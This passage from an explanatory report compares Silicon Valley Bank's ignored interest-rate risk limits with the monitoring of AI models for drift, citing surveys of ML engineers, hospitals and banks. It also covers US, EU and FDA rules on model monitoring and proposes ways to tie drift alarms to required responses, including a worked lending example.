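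Rational neglect partly explains the supervisors' behaviour, since they had a long list of findings and limited staff. It is a weaker defence of SVB's managers, because by mid-2022 the bank had a measured loss on its bonds rather than a noisy signal of a possible one.

All these judgements were made in hindsight, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve's own risk report listed low rates as a concern in 2021, and SVB's reading of the yield curve in early 2022 was conventional. If a recession had brought rates down, selling the hedges might now look like a good decision. Most of the banks with larger losses than SVB survived, and a close look at their records might reveal just as many ignored limits.

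One way to allow for hindsight is to ask what a careful manager should have done without knowing where rates would go. By that standard, SVB can be faulted for changing an assumption on weak evidence while over a limit, and for removing protection when the limit already showed too much exposure, but not for failing to predict the 2022 rise in rates.

The normalisation of deviance probably best explains why SVB tolerated the breaches for so long. A focus on short-term profit, reinforced by the bonus rules, better explains its decisions in 2022. Overloaded attention explains much of the supervisors' delay. These are judgements about one bank, and much of the evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's review of its own work.

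### What surveys show about AI monitoring

Engineers who run machine-learning systems describe some of the same pressures. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Many had trouble designing useful alerts, and false alarms led to "alert fatigue", in which people stop responding. Some kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found in "*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*" that organisations rewarded building models more than looking after data. They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in areas such as health and lending. Of these, 92% had seen neglected data problems cause trouble later, often long after the original mistake. The study did not measure how often teams ignored a real drift alarm, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical.

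Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used data from their own patients to evaluate the models for accuracy, and 44% had used such data to evaluate them for bias.

Nearly four in ten of the hospitals with models therefore did not report a local accuracy check. A small hospital may lack the staff or enough patients for a meaningful test, so a missing check doesn't prove neglect. Hospitals that did report a check may have done it only once, when the model was new. As the Perth emergency department shows, a model can pass a test in its first year and lose its calibration later.

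The most widely quoted recent figure for banks is misleading. In June 2026, American Banker ran the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The number comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals. Respondents chose which of four areas of incident response their bank was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose "kill-switch protocols", procedures for shutting down a model. A respondent whose bank has an adequate shut-off procedure could still have chosen it as the weakest of the four.

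If the respondents had picked at random, 50% would have chosen one of those two areas. The survey therefore suggests that shut-off and failure reporting are relative weak spots, but it doesn't show how many banks lack either one. Wolters Kluwer made the same mistake as the headline when it claimed in its press release that 34% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

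In the same survey, 35% of respondents chose ongoing monitoring and drift detection as the hardest risk to manage from outside AI suppliers, more than any other option. Asked which human factor most threatened their safety arrangements, 34% chose automation bias, the tendency to defer to a model's output, and 27% chose badly aligned incentives. These answers are opinions about relative importance, not measurements. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports growing concern among bank leaders that bored staff will miss the errors of models that are usually right. Slow drift makes this more likely, because staff have seen years of good results by the time the errors begin.

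Banks are spending more on AI surveillance, but false alarms remain a problem. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of banks' surveillance systems commissioned by the risk-management firm Shield. More than 90% of the banks still had to deal with large numbers of alerts, and 52% considered false positives a highly significant problem. There had been no meaningful improvement since 2024. The survey did not cover drift monitors, but staff who receive too many alerts of any kind have less time for each.

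### What the rules require

US banks have no specific duty to follow the guidance on monitoring their models that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. It adds that a good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems, and that a model whose performance has declined may need adjustment or redevelopment.

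The guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that gathers an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. Banks should still decide on suitable controls for such agents.

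SVB's case suggests why the lack of enforcement matters. The Federal Reserve's review lists two facts, that there were no regulations on rate risk and that existing guidance was general, among the things that kept supervisors from assessing it thoroughly. But a detailed rule might have required the wrong test, just as the official stress scenarios would have tested the bank against falling rates.

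The European Union's AI Act goes further by making monitoring a legal duty. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider. A loss of calibration that only costs the lender money would not normally trigger this duty.

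The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recognises that an AI device may perform worse over time as patients, clinical practice and data change. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to plan how to monitor devices once they are on the market. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to detect and respond to changes in performance. Neither the draft guidance nor the request for comment created a general duty to test every AI device for drift.

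The FDA has made updates easier through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make to a device and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan could let the manufacturer recalibrate a model on recent patients and release the new version if it passes a specified test. This could remove much of the approval delay.

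### Tying an alarm to an action

SVB had a measure, a limit and a committee that received reports, but no consequence followed from a breach. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank should decide before an incident who has authority to shut off an AI model, because a faulty model can repeat the same error thousands of times while people work out who is in charge. The consultancy Grant Thornton finds that unclear decision rights often keep financial institutions from testing their controls and incident response.

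To keep inaction from being the easiest option, an organisation can write down in advance who must respond to each alarm, by when, and what happens if that person does nothing. For instance, a lender might give its credit-risk manager ten working days to explain a calibration alarm, and automatically price new loans for a higher default rate until the manager does. The manager could cancel the price increase, but would have to give written reasons to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on loan volume.

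An organisation's response has to suit the problem. Suppose the lender from the label-delay example earns $2.00 per $100 lent when its model is right, and needs six months after the alarm to approve a new one. In that time it lends $60 million, and the old model underestimates the default rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The extra defaults cost $2.16 per $100 lent, so the lender loses $0.16 on every $100.

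| Response during the six months | Benefit if the average error is 3.6 points | Benefit if it is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Halve new lending | $48,000 | $480,000 |
| Raise prices to cover the 1.12 points visible at the alarm | $403,000 | $403,000 |

Raising prices works much better than halving lending if the drift continues as before, provided that customers accept the higher rates and can still repay. Halving lending mainly protects against an error larger than the lender can see. It also costs more if the alarm is false, because the lender gives up $600,000 of profit. A lender could therefore raise prices at the first alarm and cut lending only at a second, higher threshold.

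The rule also has to prevent people from clearing an alarm by changing the calculation. SVB may have changed its deposit assumption for honest reasons, but the change let the people responsible for the breach clear it. An organisation can require an independent reviewer to approve any change to a threshold, reference window or assumption, and can report results under both the old and new versions for a year. In the example with Seru's figures, the board would then have seen a loss of 48% of equity alongside the 26%, and could have asked which number to believe.

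Outside pressure may change behaviour. Granja and colleagues found that banks under purely national supervision were less likely to reclassify securities than banks that also answered to state regulators, who tend to be more lenient. Being audited by one of the four largest firms made no significant difference. The comparison accounts for size and other factors, but it isn't an experiment, so the two groups of banks may differ in ways the data do not capture, and Granja and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

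Since the early 1990s, US law has required regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls through fixed thresholds, a system known as prompt corrective action. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. One reason was that capital lags behind a bank's actual condition, so many banks were already in serious trouble when they crossed a threshold. SVB would not have triggered the system, because its reported capital left out the losses on its held-to-maturity bonds.

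Direct evidence is even scarcer for AI systems. The interviews with engineers show that some teams keep fallback models, but not whether those teams lose less when the environment changes. An organisation can gather some evidence itself by running a drill. It can feed artificial data with a known slow drift into a copy of its monitoring system, then record how long it takes for the alarm to sound, somebody to respond, and decisions to change.
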